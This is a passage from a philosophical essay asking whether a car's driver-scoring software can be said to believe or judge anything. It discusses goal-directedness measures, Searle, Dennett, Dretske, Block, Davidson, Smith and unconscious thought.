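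McGregor and colleagues prove that for every system whose behaviour involves no randomness, there is an environment in which that behaviour is the single best policy. It can always be an environment in which any other action makes success impossible from then on. Tesla's formula would then count as believing that disaster follows unless it gives exactly 78 to the driver with those percentages. This is a mathematical version of Dennett's lectern example. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that an observer cannot recognise agents by any special kind of behaviour. They doubt that such a contrived ascription would ever be useful, but their framework cannot rank it below a sensible one.

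Each of the other accounts needs a way to exclude such goals. Orseau and colleagues can give complicated goals less weight. MacDermott and colleagues can restrict their measure to goals about a system's effects rather than its own actions, since any fixed rule gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little.

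These precautions still leave the researcher a lot of choice about which goal to test, and that choice can greatly change the result. In the invented example of the ten alerts, the observer could replace the goal of keeping the driver attentive with the goal of alerting her whenever she has looked down for 3.5 seconds. The new goal gives exactly the same predictions as the rule, so the probability of "device" drops from 0.76 to 0.5. In MacDermott's experiments, one policy on the grid, which made random moves 10% of the time, had a MEG of 2.4 for the goal the researchers had set. Its MEG was 26.1 when a program searched for the goal over the grid's squares that fitted best.

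Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, attempts to do so measure only how well a formal model fits a system. They give the example of a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can't tell which from this maze. They argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, because a researcher who trains a program to detect goals in a neural network must still decide which goals to distinguish.

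They also point out that MacDermott's measure doesn't account for other agents. If two mice are racing for the cheese, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Drivers who learn to game their scores would cause the same difficulty in measuring the goals of a scoring system that adapts to them.

Their conclusion seems too strong when applied to Kenton's test. Once a researcher has specified the system, the variables and the change, whether the system would adapt is a matter of fact. An experiment can also distinguish between some of the mouse's possible goals, for example by feeding it first. But no list of experiments is complete, and researchers must still choose what to include in the system, as the example of the thermostat and its designers shows.

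### From a goal to a belief

A goal that fits everything a system has done so far may fail to predict what it does next. Rohin Shah raised this problem in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a forum post about Dennett. He had in mind arguments that AI could be dangerous, which depend on how a system will behave in circumstances nobody has yet observed. jbkjr replied that one can require the predictions to hold in new circumstances, but agreed that expecting them to hold takes further assumptions, for instance about how the system works inside. MEG has this weakness because it describes behaviour only in the situations a system meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's might separate true goals from accidental ones.

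Even a system with a true goal may not have beliefs in any demanding sense. When McGregor and colleagues ascribe beliefs to a system, they claim only that it behaves consistently with those beliefs, not that it reasons about them. Their framework can't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A person who has never done the multiplication can believe one without the other.

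In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo address belief more directly by examining a system's internal states, rather than comparing how well different stances predict its behavior. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't observe everything that matters.) They check whether the internal states can consistently stand for beliefs about hidden facts, and whether the system acts in the best way given those beliefs and a goal. McGregor and colleagues note that in earlier work of this kind, whenever a system's states had one such interpretation, they had others too.

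Judging is different from pursuing a goal. An examiner can judge an essay to be poor without wanting to change its author. The simplified camera reliably brings a driver's eyes back to the road, but this gives no reason to think that it has an opinion of her. Tesla's formula fails the test of changed effects, which counts against the idea that it is trying to make her drive better. Whether the 78 means anything about her to the car itself depends on how a number in a computer could come to mean something.

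## Does the car's score mean anything to the car?

The score of 78 in the car's computer seems to be about how the invented driver drives. She and the insurer who sets her premium both read it that way. Searle, who denied that McCarthy's thermostat believes anything, would say that the number is about her driving only because people read it that way. On his view, if those people all vanished, the computer would still hold a pattern of electrical charges, but the pattern wouldn't be about braking or anything else.

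### Three kinds of intentionality

Searle distinguishes three kinds of intentionality. The driver's own belief that she brakes gently has original intentionality, because it is about her braking whether or not anyone interprets it. The car's score of 78 has derived intentionality. It really is about her driving, but only because Tesla's staff designed the scale and other people use it, just as ink marks mean something because people write and read. As-if intentionality is only the appearance of meaning, as when someone says that a car hates cold mornings when it only starts badly in the cold.

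Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that no computer gets original intentionality just by running a program. Because tools are extensions of people's purposes, he says, people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. His car and adding machine, he writes, understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business".

Searle's argument is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him Chinese characters, which he can tell apart only by their shapes, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about a story as well as a native speaker would. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding.

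A room that used Tesla's formula would be much simpler. A clerk could receive a card with the numbers 3, 5, 20, 0, 0, 0 and 0, do the arithmetic and write 78 on the back, without knowing that the card has anything to do with cars.

One objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reports that the philosopher Ned Block thinks the man might then be running, without knowing it, a second system that does understand Chinese. Searle answers that this second system would know only which squiggle follows which, not that any of them refers to hamburgers. But this assumes what he needs to show,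 since his opponents think that a system with good enough rules would know what the squiggles refer to. His answer is more convincing for the clerk, because it's hard to see how two lines of arithmetic could know anything about brakes.

Another objection matters more for the car, which has cameras and motion sensors. Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot that could see and move. Searle replied that the man could be inside the robot too. Some of the characters he received would come from its camera, and some he sent out would move its legs, but he wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before. The camera doesn't help the man understand, but the robot's states could still be about what is in front of it. A driver knows about the road even though no single nerve cell in the driver's brain does.

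Searle thinks that brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers, and that other materials might have the same powers. He doesn't identify these powers, so we can't check whether a car has them.

### The coin machine that moved to Panama

In a 1987 essay, Dennett replied that people have only derived intentionality too. He starts with the coin checker in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the checker into a certain physical state, and it accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight can put it into the same state, and people then say it has made a mistake. The checker is a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters and slugs, only because its makers and owners want quarters.

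Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. The quarter-balboas that American mints struck for Panama between 1966 and 1984 are made from the same stock as US quarters, and drinks machines can't distinguish the two coins. If a Panamanian drinks company chose the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, the same physical state now means "quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. If the device got to Panama by accident, Dennett thinks the state it enters when it accepts its first quarter-balboa means nothing, because nobody has yet chosen it to detect quarter-balboas.

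Searle could agree with all of this, since he thinks a machine's meaning comes from its users. Dennett then imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect her. She won't be awake to guide it, so it has to find energy, recognise dangers, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. According to Searle, the plans would have no meaning of their own, because she built the robot to serve her purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described people as "survival machines" that preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived because of the purpose it serves, then ours is also derived, from natural selection.

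The fact that engineers designed a car for a purpose isn't a strong reason to think its states can't have their own meaning. People didn't choose the functions of their eyes and brains, and they can still mean things.

It is less convincing as an argument that human meaning is derived in the same way as the 78's. Tesla's engineers can give the number a meaning because they have thoughts about driving, whereas natural selection has no thoughts to pass on. Dennett accepts this and thinks it is a strength of his account, because the chain of borrowed meaning then ends in something that needs no mind. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* quotes a critic who wrote in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, making a perfect machine doesn't require knowing how to make it. Dennett compares this with a computer that does perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. But if natural selection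 can produce meaning where there was none before, a defender of original intentionality can say it began this way. The 78 also needs people to keep interpreting it, whereas a driver's belief that the light is red makes her brake even if nobody interprets it.

Dennett also concludes that there is sometimes no fact about what a thought means. A frog will snap at a lead pellet. If the signal from its eye means "fly", the signal is false, but if it means "small dark moving thing", it is true. When both readings fit the signal's function equally well, he thinks nothing further could settle which is right. This is much harder to accept about oneself than about frogs, since most people feel sure they know what they mean. Dennett thinks evolution doesn't guarantee that they do. Not all philosophers who share his respect for evolution agree with him. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) traces one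 such disagreement to his view that the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance, which leaves some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes.

If Dennett's argument works, the driver and the car belong in the same category. But the argument doesn't show that the score of 78 does anything for the car that the driver's beliefs do for her.

### How a state can be wrong

The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that shuffling symbols isn't enough for thought, but he believed engineers could find out what to add. He wanted a recipe for thought and insisted that its ingredients couldn't include anyone's interpretations. In a passage quoted in the course notes, he compares including them to "making candy out of candy".

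Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, thinks that a car's tachometer represents the engine's speed, and that having the function of indicating that speed is enough for it to do so. A belief must also help to control what the system does, and it must do so because of what it represents. He gives the example of someone who covers a hole in the wall with a picture of a black horse. A picture of a white cow would have covered it just as well, so what the picture shows plays no part in covering the hole.

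Dretske's 1986 paper on misrepresentation, which Feser (2010) goes through step by step, uses the example of a doorbell. A ring normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit rings the bell when nobody is pressing the button, the ring doesn't indicate that someone is. Indication alone can't be false, just as smoke can't indicate a fire that isn't there. But the bell's function is to indicate that someone is pressing the button, so a ring that fails to do this is a mistake. Dretske thought that nothing could have meaning unless it could get things wrong, and Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes him on why this matters.

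A doorbell gets its function from people. Dretske looked for functions that nobody assigns, and he first considered biological needs. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field and lead them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into that water instead. If the function of the bacteria's magnets is to indicate safe water, the bacteria have been misled. But if the function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, the magnets are still indicating correctly as they lead the bacteria to the surface. We can't determine which function the magnets have from the bacteria's need to avoid oxygen.

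In 1988, Dretske argued that a state can come to mean something to the system itself through learning. Suppose a rat gets food only if it presses a lever while a lamp is on. From the start, some state of its brain occurs whenever the lamp is on, but this state has no effect on whether the rat presses. After enough meals, the state comes to make the rat press because it indicates that the lamp is on, not because anyone wired it to. Dretske says that indicating the lamp is now the state's function. If a reflection later sets off the state, the rat presses and gets no food, and the mistake is the rat's own. The philosopher Stephen Stich describes the result as "a belief, or at least a proto-belief".

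Here is how some of the states in a car compare with the rat's.

| State | What it normally indicates | Who or what gave it this function | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tachometer reading | Engine speed | The manufacturer | Nothing, unless someone reads it |
| Record of hard braking | The driver braking sharply | Tesla | The score |
| Distraction camera's "looking down" state | Where the driver is looking | The manufacturer | The warning |
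| The rat's brain state | The lamp | The rat's own learning | Pressing the lever |

The distraction camera comes closest to the rat, since its state triggers a warning because of what that state indicates. However, engineers noticed the connection and used it, whereas the rat's brain made the connection itself.

### Whose mistake is a pothole?

Suppose a car hits a pothole and briefly slows at 0.35 g, although the driver hasn't touched the brake. The sensor responds to the jolt as it should, and the software records hard braking. That record is true if it means that the car slowed at more than 0.3 g, but false if it means that the driver braked hard.

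Tesla wants to know how people drive, so by Tesla's standards the record is a mistake. Suppose a highways agency buys the same records to find damaged roads. For the agency, the pothole is a correct detection and a driver who brakes hard is a false alarm. Nothing in the car has changed, just as nothing in the coin device changed in Panama. The car misrepresents the driver only in the sense that a faulty doorbell misleads the people in the house. The error belongs to Tesla's scoring system, and the driver pays for it if her premium goes up.

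The imaginary software that updates its weights every night from collision data is a harder case. Suppose that after a bad winter, potholes cause half the records of hard braking in one city. Software with fixed weights would treat records of hard braking there as before. The learning software would give them less weight because they no longer predict as many collisions. It would still be wrong about individuals, since drivers who really do brake hard would lose too few points and those who hit potholes would still lose some. But the effect of a record on the score would now depend on what such records have indicated in the past, as Dretske's theory requires, and the software would have made that adjustment without an engineer.

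Tesla's published weights also come from driving data, but Tesla did the modelling and then set the weights to fixed values. If anything learned that hard braking predicts collisions, it was the company and its computers.

Dretske did think that a machine could acquire original intentionality by learning, although it couldn't have any when new. He probably wouldn't have attributed it to this software, though. He describes a cognitive system as one that controls behaviour to meet needs and satisfy desires. The rat presses the lever because it gets food. The software adjusts a number to match crash data because people programmed it to, and a wrong score does it no harm. Dennett could object that natural selection made the rat hungry much as people programmed the software. Even so, the rat's learning helps to keep it alive, while the software's learning helps an insurance business.

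Fodor found a different problem. According to Dretske, a state can be wrong only after learning has settled its function. Fodor asked whether learning ends at a definite point. If a rat presses the lever at a reflection while it is still learning, the state may come to indicate "lamp or reflection". The problem is worse for software that updates every night, because it never finishes learning. A pothole could always count as part of what its records indicate, rather than as a source of error. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that learning doesn't give Dretske the possibility of error that he needs.

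Dretske's requirement that a state be a reliable indicator may also be too strict. Dennett points out that many animals, including fish, are very sensitive to shapes with left-right symmetry. In nature, such a shape is usually another animal facing them, which may be about to attack. A fish loses little by fleeing from some harmless symmetrical shapes, but it may get eaten if it waits for better evidence. A state can therefore have the function of warning about predators even if it is often wrong. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining reliable correlation with function fails, but thinks it points towards a better theory.

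A related approach explains a signal's meaning by how those who receive it use it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of monkeys with different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees, and those that hear the eagle call look up. The leopard call means "leopard" because running into the trees is the right thing to do when there is a leopard.

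If we apply this idea to the score, its meaning depends on who acts on it. Tesla's insurance business charges more when the score is low, which is the right thing to do if the driver is likely to cost it money. On this reading, a low score means something like "this driver will be expensive" to the insurer. The car doesn't drive any differently, so the score means nothing to it. In California, where the premium doesn't depend on the score, the only user left may be a driver who wants to improve. The record of a yellow light in version 2.2 is different, because the scoring software itself used it to decide whether the braking should count.

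### A machine that looks up its answers

Dretske's theory makes meaning depend on how a system came to behave as it does. Block argued in 1981 that intelligence, too, depends on more than behaviour, since it depends on what happens inside a system. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation of limited length, such as an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, so a very large team of programmers could, in principle, write a sensible reply to everything a person might type at every point. The machine stores these conversations. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that exactly matches the one so far and prints the next line.

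The replies of Block's machine would be as good as an intelligent person's, but it plays back stored replies instead of working them out. Block thinks the machine itself is about as intelligent as a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. His example shows only that one kind of program isn't enough for intelligence, whereas Searle thinks no program is enough for understanding.

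Critics usually reply that nobody could build the machine. Even if a person had only ten sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible conversations after eighty turns, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence. If being intelligent just meant being able to give sensible replies, the machine would be intelligent whether or not anyone could build it.

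He seems to be right about the definition, but the reply still matters for how we judge real machines. A system that handles far more situations than it could have stored must be doing something other than looking up answers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make this point about a language model that learned to play the board game Othello, which has too many possible positions for the model to have memorised. Good behaviour over a wide enough range is therefore evidence of a certain kind of inner process, even if the two aren't the same thing.

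The machine is awkward for Dennett's claim that anything we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs to it is a believer. An observer could predict its replies by treating it as a person with opinions and a good memory, which would be far shorter than listing the stored conversations. Dennett could accept that the machine has beliefs, which few people would find plausible. He could also say that the observer has found a pattern in the programmers' beliefs. But then predicting the machine's replies would no longer be enough to count it as a believer, and he would have to look at how it came to give them.

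A lookup table for the car would be practical. Tesla's formula uses six percentages and one yes-or-no answer. If the percentages were whole numbers from 0 to 100, there would be 101⁶ × 2 possible combinations, or about 2.1 trillion. A table with one score for each would take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A car that used the table would give every driver the same score as one that used the formula.

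But the table would contain nothing that could be a belief about the invented driver's risk. By McCarthy's criteria, the best candidate was the collision figure that the formula calculates as a step towards her score. The table goes straight from her percentages to 78, without that figure.

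## What does judging require beyond giving a score?

By McCarthy's criteria, Tesla's software may believe that drivers like the one in the invented example have about 0.7 collisions per million miles. Judging means taking a position on how things are or how good they are, and many philosophers think it requires much more than producing a number.

### From a jolt to a reprimand

Suppose the driver brakes sharply because a child has run into the road. The car's sensors detect that it is slowing at more than 0.3 g. The software classifies this as hard braking, as it does every other sharp stop, and scores her by a standard that rates drivers higher the less they brake hard. A passenger who felt the same jolt might agree that she braked hard and will lose points, and still judge that she drove well.

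If she had been speeding past a school at the time, he might also condemn her. This goes beyond judging that she took a risk, because he holds her responsible for it and thinks she should have slowed down. A nurse who drives home from work at 2 am also takes a risk, and the formula takes points from her as it does from the speeding driver, but few people would blame her for the hours she works.

People can give scores without judging anyone. The clerk who worked out the 78 from a card of numbers didn't know that they concerned cars, so he has no opinion of the driver, although he is capable of judging drivers. A driving examiner who used the same formula and believed that the result showed how safely the woman drives would be judging her. Both would write down 78, so the difference must lie in how they understand and use the number.

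### Why a parrot's "red" is not a judgement

Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and, following him, Robert Brandom hold that the parrot does not judge that anything is red, however reliable it becomes. Nor does a thermometer judge that a room is warm. A person who calls something red responds to the colour as the parrot does, but she also makes a claim that she can defend and others can challenge. Her claim commits her to the thing being coloured and not green. If she learns that a red bulb is lighting it, she has a reason to take the claim back.

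The argument is about what makes a response mean anything. A trainer could have taught the parrot to squawk "That's green" or "Good morning" at the same objects, and the parrot would otherwise be no different. When a person says "That's red", it is a claim about colour because of what follows from it and what counts against it. Brandom explains that, for Sellars's purposes, it is not essential whether the responder is a sentient organism or a device that merely responds, since neither is yet a genuine observer.

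The car's record of hard braking has a consequence, a lower score. Version 2.2 also allowed for one reason not to count hard braking, a yellow light that the car had recognised. In these respects the car does slightly more than the parrot. But Tesla's engineers chose that exception, and the software could not have made another for the child in the road. It also cannot draw the other conclusions that a passenger would draw from a sharp stop, such as that the brakes work.

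Sellars and Brandom make a good case that a response with no connections to anything else is not a judgement. It is less clear why something must be able to discuss its reasons in order to judge. A dog that stops digging when it smells that the bone is gone seems to have responded to a reason for stopping, though it can't tell anyone that reason.

### The idea that one could be wrong

Donald Davidson argued that a creature can't believe anything without some idea that its beliefs could be false. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies reconstructs Davidson's argument from "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). The argument is that a creature with any thoughts, including desires and hopes, must have beliefs, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language.

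Davidson supports the claim about the concept of belief with the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The man's surprise involves more than replacing one belief with another, because he realises that what he believed was false. Davidson thinks that only a creature capable of such surprise has beliefs. This requirement is stricter than Dretske's, since Dretske's rat could be wrong without realising that it could be.

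Davidson supports the step to language with an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of an object but not its distance, because finding the distance takes a view from a second place. Similarly, he suggests, a creature gets the idea of how things really are by comparing its own view of an object with someone else's, which requires language. He admits that he cannot prove that this is the only way. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as doubting, not denying, that creatures without language think.

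Davidson accepts that people explain and predict animals' behaviour by ascribing beliefs to them, and that they often have no better method, but he doesn't think this settles whether animals have beliefs. An observer who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's movements than to say it wanted to destroy a plane. Davidson says she could be justified in thinking so, but she would be wrong. The missile moves as it does because the people who built it had that desire. He could say the same about a car that penalises hard braking.

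Babies are a problem for his argument. Roskies points out that the problem depends on what "the concept of belief" means. If it means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, most developmental psychologists think children lack it until about age four. Yet two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe something. Some experiments suggest that babies understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they do, the concept doesn't require language.

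The concept of belief could instead mean a simpler grasp that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks babies have this grasp too, if surprise is the test, as Davidson proposed. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy there. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

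Davidson could have replied with his distinction between being surprised and being startled. A baby may look longer because what it sees doesn't match what it expected, without thinking that its expectation was false. The imaginary scoring software that updates its weights every night also registers mismatches. If looking longer were enough to show that a baby has the idea of being wrong, it would be hard to explain why the software doesn't have that idea.

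Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, distinguishes between a system revising a claim because the claim has been shown to be mistaken and a system just changing its state in response to new inputs. If a bad day drops out of the driver's 30-day average and her score rises from 78 to 81, the system has changed its state without concluding that 78 was wrong.

Rousse gives the example of a cat that has learned to associate the sound of a tin opener with food. The cat expects to be fed, but it can't ask itself whether the sound is good evidence of food. Rousse therefore says it doesn't judge that someone is preparing its meal. He accepts that people rarely ask themselves such questions either. To judge, in his view, they need only be able to defend or revise what they think when the question comes up.

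That answers the worry that his account makes people too intellectual, but not the worry about animals. If the cat runs to the kitchen and finds an empty bowl, it has got something wrong, and the natural way to say so is "it thought there was food". If we refuse to call this a judgement, we need another word for what the cat has in common with a hungry person who runs to the same kitchen.

### Reckoning and caring

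The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought judging requires more than reasons and the idea of error. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he called what computers do "reckoning". They handle representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but they don't understand what the representations are about. Smith thought judgement includes knowing the difference between appearance and reality and deferring to reality. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) explains deferring as knowing that the world takes precedence when a representation doesn't match it.

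Smith gives the example of a computer whose user tells it to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer has no means of understanding the difference between the particular stick its user meant and "whatever is in the drive".

A distraction camera is in the same position with the driver, especially as EU rules forbid it to identify her. It responds to whoever is in the driver's seat. A passenger could also mistake the driver for her twin sister, but if he found out, he would realise that he had been criticising the wrong woman and owed one of them an apology.

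Smith also thought that a system must care about getting things right. Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a talk in his memory, quotes his view that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it". Smith wrote that computers represent the world in ways that matter to people, but that nothing matters to the computers. This might be important because an examiner who cares about being fair will wonder if she missed a yellow light, whereas the scoring software will keep using a dirty camera until someone notices the problem.

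But Smith meant several things by judgement. He described it as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and Keer notes that he also meant the quality people lack when we say they have no judgement. A prejudiced passenger who decides at a glance that the driver is hopeless has very poor judgement, but he has still judged her. "My car thinks I'm a bad driver" could therefore be true of a car that was neither wise nor fair. The passenger does, however, have an opinion about a particular woman that he takes to be true, and having such an opinion is the part of Smith's account that the car most clearly fails to meet.

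### Three theories of inference

A passenger who judges that the driver is careless usually infers it from something, such as three sharp stops in a mile. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding this inference takes, and *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets out three theories with different requirements.

Paul Boghossian's theory is the most demanding. He holds that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it. She needn't be thinking about her own beliefs, and the premises may support the conclusion poorly. Boghossian connects this requirement with responsibility, saying that we can blame people for reasoning badly because reasoning is something they do, rather than something that happens in them.

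Tesla's software fails this test because nothing in it takes hard braking to be evidence of danger. The statisticians who derived the weight for hard braking made that judgment, so a driver who thinks the weight is unfair would complain to them.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that much inference is simpler and can be unconscious. On their theory, a mind infers when a built-in rule takes it directly from one thought to another because of how the thoughts are structured. One such rule goes from "this is F" and "if this is F, it is G" to "this is G", whatever F and G stand for. A built-in rule may be a bad one, and distractions may often stop the mind from following it. But the thoughts must have parts that combine somewhat like words in a sentence.

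The software comes closest to meeting this theory's requirements. It has a built-in rule that leads directly from the driver's percentages to her score. But the percentages are separate numbers with little of a sentence's structure, and the step from hard braking to risk depends on a weight specific to braking. A programmer could get much closer by storing statements such as "if a driver often brakes hard, she is a high risk" and adding a general rule for drawing conclusions from them. Even then, the theory is about steps between thoughts, so the result would count as an inference under it only if the stored statements were already thoughts.

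Cameron Buckner wanted a theory of inference that includes animals and babies, so he counts some judgements of similarity as inferences. His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions normally leave giraffes alone because a kick can be deadly, but these lions have learned that a giraffe in a sandy riverbed gets stuck and can't kick. A lioness who sees one there treats the situation as similar to her earlier successes and attacks. Gottlieb and colleagues add that if the sand were too shallow, she would be kicked in the head, but she would still have made an inference, though a bad one.

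This theory lowers the bar for animals by not requiring a grasp of rules or reasons, but Tesla's formula still doesn't meet it. The formula doesn't compare the driver with anyone, and it has learned nothing from earlier cases. A program that looked for past drivers whose braking resembled hers, and checked how many had crashed, would be more like the lioness. But it still wouldn't use its conclusion to choose what to do, and Buckner is mainly concerned with how animals make such choices.

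Gottlieb and colleagues also suggest that a step in thought is probably an association if conditioning can change it but reasons can't. For example, if someone gets sick after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, its smell may make her feel ill even after she learns that the cause was poison in that one serving. Knowing this doesn't change the association, though eating lutefisk many times without getting sick might. The researchers devised this test for LLMs, and whether LLMs infer is disputed.

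By this test, the software that updates every night seems to associate hard braking with collisions, and it could lose that association much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes before food. Tesla's formula is fixed, so it doesn't learn even in this way.

### What if the driver could object?

Suppose the driver could tell the system that she braked for a child. If the system deleted the event whenever anyone objected, it would be no closer to judging, because a lie would work as well as the truth. A better system would check its recordings and delete the event if they showed a child in the road, but keep it if the road was empty. If removing the event lowered her hard-braking figure from 3 to 2, her score would rise from 78 to about 87.

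Rousse lists six capacities that make someone answerable for what they claim. The table compares Tesla's software with this imaginary system.

| Capacity | Tesla's software | System that checks objections |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding itself by the norms of a practice | Applies Tesla's thresholds but can't accept or reject them | The same |
| Forming commitments about what is so | Stores figures, which may not be commitments | Upholds or withdraws particular claims |
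| Keeping them over time | Averages up to 30 days of scores | Also keeps a record of its corrections |
| Noticing conflicts with evidence | A yellow light at most (version 2.2) | Whatever its recordings can show |
| Revising them when they prove mistaken, and wanting to | No | Revises them, but only because engineers made it do so |
| Explaining them to others | Tesla publishes the formula | Can point to the recording that decided the matter |

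The imaginary system does much of what Sellars and Brandom require, since it responds to reasons for and against its claims. It also treats an earlier claim as mistaken, which is at least part of what Davidson requires. Smith would object that being right still doesn't matter to it.

The system's main weakness is that it can consider only the kinds of reason its engineers thought of. The driver might say that she stopped sharply because her passenger was having a seizure, or that the "child" in the recording was a cardboard cut-out outside a shop. A person who had never heard either excuse could see at once why it mattered. A system that could do the same, and reconsider similar cases without being told to, would have a much better claim to be judging her driving.

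The system can take eight points off the nurse's score for her night shifts without being a moral agent or having any idea of what she could have known and done differently. To condemn her, it would also need both, and it is disputed whether anything without consciousness could be a moral agent.

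## Can there be thought without consciousness?

Someone who accepts that the car judges its owner can build an argument about minds in general:

1. The car judges that its owner is a bad driver.
2. Judging is a kind of thinking.
3. The car isn't conscious.
4. Therefore, there can be thought without consciousness.

The conclusion follows only if "judging" means the same thing throughout the argument. If judging is only giving a grade, as a machine does when it sorts eggs by size, then the car judges, but judging needn't be thinking. If judging means taking a position on how well someone drives, it is certainly thinking, but Tesla's software meets few of the conditions for it. Someone who is sure that only conscious beings think can also reverse the argument and conclude from the car's lack of consciousness that it doesn't judge.

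Most people would agree that the car isn't conscious, since they are reluctant to ascribe feelings to machines. But in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested, as speculation, that even a thermostat might have some simple experience. In people, experience seems to accompany information processing in the brain. This processing gets simpler from people to mice, slugs and simple circuits, but Chalmers could find no point at which experience would obviously stop. A thermostat has three states, so it might have three experiences, perhaps as plain as a field of solid black, white or grey. If he is right, the car may have experiences too and wouldn't be an example of thought without consciousness, although experiences that simple would not be opinions about anyone's driving.

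### Unconscious thinking in people

The conclusion could be true even if the car doesn't prove it, and the best evidence for it comes from people. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. Believing this doesn't feel like anything, and she may go months without thinking about it, yet she relies on it when she packs her passport for Zurich. Philosophers call this a standing belief. Semler points out that the most popular theories of belief don't require experience. They define a belief by inner representations, patterns of behaviour, or its causes and effects.

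Holding a standing belief isn't an activity, though, so Kaitlyn's isn't quite an example of thinking. Smithies (2012) mentions a closer example in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*. People sometimes realise that they have solved a problem without consciously working on it, which suggests that they were reasoning about it unconsciously.

Psychologists routinely rely on unconscious states. David Marr explained vision as a series of steps that starts with the pattern of light on the two retinas and ends with solid shapes arranged in space. People experience the shapes but not the steps. Shevlin observes that other researchers study the psychology of insects, and even bacteria, without assuming that these organisms are conscious. When experiments showed that scrub jays remember where and when they hid their food, the researchers called this "episodic-like" memory, which left open whether the birds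 relive anything.

The people in these examples are conscious, however, and Kaitlyn can call her belief to mind whenever she likes. The examples show that a conscious being can have thoughts it isn't aware of, but a car that thought would have to do so without ever having been conscious of anything.

### What blindsight shows

In the 1970s, surgeons removed part of the visual cortex of a patient known as D.B., who afterwards reported seeing nothing in much of the left half of his field of view. When Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed lights there and asked him to point to them, he did so fairly accurately. He could also tell a large X from an O far more often than chance would predict, though he insisted that he was guessing. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues described another patient, T.N., who had lost the visual cortex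 on both sides of his brain to strokes. He walked down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything.

Blindsight shows that information from the eyes can guide what people do even when they say they see nothing. Blindsight is much weaker evidence that they have unconscious beliefs. The patient D.B. chose between X and O only because an experimenter told him to, and patients like him make little use of such information unless prompted. A thirsty patient doesn't reach for a glass of water in the blind part of his field of view, as he would if he believed it was there.

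Blindsight may not be entirely unconscious either. D.B. sometimes felt that something was there, and the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight patients have faint conscious vision that they hesitate to call seeing. If he is right, blindsight doesn't even show that people can perceive things without experiencing them.

### Could the state become conscious?

Searle accepted that people have unconscious beliefs and desires. But in 1990, and again in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argued that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. He called this the connection principle.

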